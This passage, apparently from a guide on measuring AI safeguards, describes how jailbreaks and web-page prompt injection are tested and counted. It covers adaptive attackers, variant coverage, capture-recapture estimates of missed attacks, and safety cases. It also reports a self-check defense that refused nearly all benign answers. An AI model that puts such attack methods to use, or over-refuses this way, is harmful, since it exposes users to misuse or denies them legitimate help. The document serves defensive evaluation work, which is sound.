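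A count of successes also doesn't measure harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes tests that end as soon as a model produces harmful content, because they don't show whether anyone could use that content. It proposes measuring how much a model improves people's ability to do a harmful task, compared with ordinary tools such as web search. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so a company might reserve them for the most dangerous types of requests and ask experts to rate the rest.

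### 2. Measure the same requests without an attack

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, measures how much jailbreaks increase a model's rate of unsafe answers. It tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests across 11 categories of harm, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. On average, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points, which the benchmark calls the Resilience Gap.

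| Category | Unsafe without a jailbreak | Unsafe with a jailbreak | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Comparing answers with and without jailbreaks shows that jailbreaks caused most of the unsafe answers about violence and weapons but did not increase those involving sexual content. Testing only with jailbreaks would hide this difference, because the three categories would look about equally vulnerable.

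MLCommons publishes an overall result for each model, but it pools the results for each category of harm and each type of jailbreak across all eight models. Readers therefore can't tell which attacks still work against a particular model. Models could differ widely, since the three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the rewritten requests.

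The benchmark's automated judge is another weakness. On a human-labeled sample, it marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. With those error rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers as unsafe, even if all of them were safe, but it marked fewer than 19%. Its error rates on the benchmark must have been different, so the rates from the labeled sample can't be used to correct the published results.

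### 3. Report coverage as well as the best result

If different variants of a jailbreak work on different requests, an attacker who tries them all will get more answers than the best variant's success rate suggests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a paper from May 2026, proposes two measures to report alongside the ASR:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − average ASR) ÷ best ASR

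Union Coverage = share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds

Suppose a tester tries three variants on ten requests. Variant A succeeds on requests 1 to 6, B on 5 to 7, and C on 7 to 9. The best ASR is 60% and the average is 40%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is (60 − 40) ÷ 60, or 0.33. Union Coverage is 90%. If the company blocked variant A, the best ASR would fall to 30%, but an attacker could still get answers to five of the ten requests.

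The paper tested variants of two jailbreaks on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Union Coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded, was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single variant's attack success rate. In one test, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 81% of requests and the average variant on 16%, but every request was vulnerable to at least one of them.

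Both measures depend on which variants the tester includes. Adding a useless fourth variant to the example would raise the Variant Sensitivity Measure from 0.33 to 0.5, although the attack would be no different. Union Coverage never falls as testers add variants, and some of any increase may come from the extra tries, since Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers just by repeating requests. Testers should therefore report how many variants they used and compare the result with what they get from running the best variant the same number of times.

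### 4. Pair attacks with harmless counterparts

A test should include harmless requests that resemble the attacks, so that a defense can't score well by blocking everything. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes such a test for AI search engines, which answer questions by summarizing web pages. Publishers can legitimately rewrite their pages to make these engines more likely to use them, but an attacker can do the same to spread a false claim. For each of 247 questions, the researchers had a language model rewrite one source page in both ways, once keeping the facts and once adding a targeted falsehood.

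One existing defense has the model check its own answer against its sources. On Llama 4 Scout, this cut the attack success rate from 54.7% to 0.4%. But it also refused 98.4% of answers when the pages were unaltered, and accuracy on those questions fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. A test that contained only attacks would have missed the refusals and the drop in accuracy.

In the same comparison, the Granite Guardian filter sometimes helped the attacker. With Llama 4 Scout, it made the outcome worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues think it was removing accurate passages that contradicted the false claim. Their own detector did much better, cutting the average attack success rate across three models from 55.7% to 29.2% with almost no effect on accuracy.

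In this test, however, a language model wrote both versions of each page, and real publishers may write differently. The attacker also didn't adapt to the detector, whereas real attackers may learn to avoid it. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless pages, but attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### 5. Let attackers respond, and record their effort

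Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not regard a defense as robust if they have tested it only on a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets some attackers revise a malicious web page for up to ten rounds after seeing how the defended agent responds, while others can only reuse pages developed against a different agent. Testers should report results for these two groups separately, because many more people can copy an attack than develop one.

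Evaluations should also show how attackers' success rises with effort. Li and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks on one of their harnesses in response to each failure.

| Revisions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which an attack had succeeded | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

The flat curve is reassuring, but these percentages match 3, 4 and 5 successes out of 28, so the test may have included only a few dozen tasks. The curve may also be flat because this particular attacker ran out of new attacks to try.

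For human attackers, the time they spend is more informative than the number of attempts they make. Clymer and colleagues propose that each red-teamer work through a list of harmful requests while the company plots how many the model has answered against the time spent evading its safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. When red-teamers would have been banned, they keep their accounts, but the company adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. The plot can show that a defense makes attackers work much longer, even if they eventually succeed as often as before.

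The public is much larger than any red team, and people can share the jailbreaks they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend continuing red-team tests after release and letting the red team search social media and black markets for jailbreaks.

### 6. Estimate what the defense misses in real use

To track the attacks its defense misses, a company can have people review a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm, much as social media platforms estimate the prevalence of harmful content. The alarms leave out these attacks, and even a good red team can't show which attacks people actually send.

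Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of a million unflagged requests, along with the answers, and find three successful attacks. The best estimate for the whole million is 1,500, with a plausible range of about 300 to 4,400. If they had found none, there could still be as many as 1,500. Reviewers can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where they expect misuse and weighting the results to match overall traffic.

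Capture-recapture is another way to estimate the missing attacks. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. A company can use two detectors instead of two catches, after reviewers have removed the false alarms:

total attacks ≈ (attacks caught by A × attacks caught by B) ÷ attacks caught by both

Suppose detector A caught 60 attacks and detector B caught 50, including 30 that A also caught. B therefore caught half of the attacks that A found. If B also caught half of all attacks, there were 100 in total. The two detectors found 80 different attacks between them, so they missed about 20.

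This works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to catch an attack because A caught it. Two detectors that both look for suspicious wording are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous attacks and 100 legitimate-looking ones, and each detector catches 80% of the conspicuous attacks and 10% of the others. Each catches 90 attacks, about 65 of which the other also catches. The formula gives a total of 125 attacks instead of 200, which implies that the detectors missed about 10 when they actually missed 85, nearly all of them legitimate-looking.

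We can compare the two methods using figures from *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which used two automated judges to look for harmful content in 4 million answers from a small model under a jailbreak attack. People then checked samples of the answers flagged by both judges, by only one, and by neither. Those samples imply that at least one judge caught about 29,000 harmful answers. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of about 20,000 more that both judges missed. But people found 3 harmful answers among 96 that neither judge had flagged, which implies that both judges missed about 119,000.

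The second estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 40,000 to 340,000. Still, the estimates differ in the direction we would expect if both judges tended to miss the same kinds of answer. A company should therefore treat a capture-recapture estimate as a probable minimum, and use detectors that rely on different information, such as a text filter and reports from victims. Random review does not require detectors to be independent, but reviewers can still miss attacks that look legitimate.

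### 7. Keep old tests alongside new ones

Testers need new attacks to keep up with attackers, but changing the test makes it hard to tell whether the defense has improved. MLCommons reported an average Resilience Gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. It warns that the drop doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

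The solution is to run both the old and new defenses on both sets of attacks, much as researchers ran old and new spam filters on many years of spam. The ASRs might look like this:

| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old defense | 20% | 40% |
| New defense | 5% | 25% |

A company that tested each defense only on the attacks current at the time would see the ASR rise from 20% to 25% and might conclude that the new defense was worse. The full table shows that the new defense is better against both sets of attacks, and that the attacks have become harder to stop. Old tests also show whether an abandoned attack has started working again. But they become less informative if developers train models on them, so testers should keep some of the attacks private.

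### 8. Decide whether the evidence is good enough

These measurements don't determine how much remaining risk a company should accept. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also recommends involving outside experts and suggests publishing the justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

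That justification can be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. An inability case argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, while a control case argues that safeguards will prevent people from misusing a model that is capable of causing it.

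The example control case from Clymer and colleagues requires the developer to keep testing after release and to fix a problem within a month of predicting that risk will exceed a set limit. In an illustrative simulation, risk took three months to reach the limit after someone released a universal jailbreak, so the developer had enough time to respond. A month would be far too long for an attack that needs only a few requests or a few days.

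Their safety case also covers only novices, and it depends on experts having correctly ruled out every route to causing harm except one.

Companies can also set different standards for themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or compare them between models. The first of its four proposed principles is comparability across companies.

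### What to publish, and what to keep private

A detailed breakdown helps customers and researchers, but it can also show attackers which methods to try. MLCommons therefore shares its jailbreaks and the rewritten requests only with authorized auditors, under controlled conditions. This also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test. Zheng and colleagues require people to request access to their data and have held back ten of the most sensitive pages.

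How much detail to publish depends on the type of harm. MLCommons plans to publish each model's results by category once it can give reliable margins of error, but it expects to keep pooling the results for indiscriminate weapons. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that separate results for each model would help organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation. Publishing a weakness is also riskier when developers can't fix it, as with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

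A reasonable compromise is to publish success rates for broad kinds of attack and let independent auditors check the details. Auditors matter because a company chooses its own tests and has an interest in making its defense look good. They may need to see some customers' messages to check the estimates from real traffic, and this access needs strict privacy rules.

The table below is a template for a one-page report, with made-up figures. A real report would also include the versions tested, the dates, the number of attempts and margins of error, and might divide attacks into more kinds.

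| Measurement | Conspicuous attacks | Legitimate-looking attacks | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on old test, without → with defense | 60% → 3% | 50% → 45% | Public |
| ASR on new test, without → with defense | 62% → 6% | 55% → 50% | Public |
| Unsafe answers to the same requests without a jailbreak | 1% | 1% | Public |
| Union Coverage of 20 variants, with defense | 15% | 70% | Public |
| Requests answered after 1, 10 and 100 hours of red-teaming | 5%, 20%, 60% | 40%, 70%, 85% | Public, after any urgent fixes |
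| Harmless counterparts blocked | 0.2% | 4% | Public |
| Successes the judge missed | 5% | 30% | Public |
| Failures the judge counted as successes | 3% | 5% | Public |
| Attempts detected per month, before → after defense | 5,000 → 2,000 | 300 → 700 | Public |
| Estimated successes per month in real use | 50 (20–120) | 900 (300–2,100) | Public |
| Experts' rating of harm per success | Low | Medium to high | Public summary, full reasons for auditors |
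| Attack texts, filter settings and reviewed messages | Withheld | Withheld | Auditors only |
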